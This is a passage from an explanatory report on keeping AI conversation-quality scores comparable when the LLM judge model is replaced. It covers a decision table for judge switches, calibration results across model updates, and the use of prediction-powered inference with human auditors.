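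| What the test finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Most conversations get the same score, or good and bad ones score alike | Don't use the new judge |
| The ranking changes more than it does when one judge scores twice | Rescore old conversations, or keep the old judge |
| Scores are higher or lower, but the ranking holds | Adjust the scores |

The cutoffs were set after seeing results from three model updates, then applied unchanged to two others. For the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test indicated that an adjustment was needed. On a larger set of texts, the two judges disagreed about whether a text passed in 33% of cases before the adjustment and 19% after it.

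Individual scores are harder to convert. For the Qwen and Gemma updates, the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores had moved. A company that needs last year's individual scores on the new scale therefore has to rescore last year's conversations with the new judge, so it needs to have kept them.

Prediction-powered inference combines auditors' scores for some conversations with a judge's scores to estimate the pass rate the auditors would give if they scored every conversation. A better judge makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change what it measures, so a company can publish the figure every quarter as its long-term record and replace the judge whenever it needs to. The auditors' standards can still drift, so they also need to rescore some old conversations.
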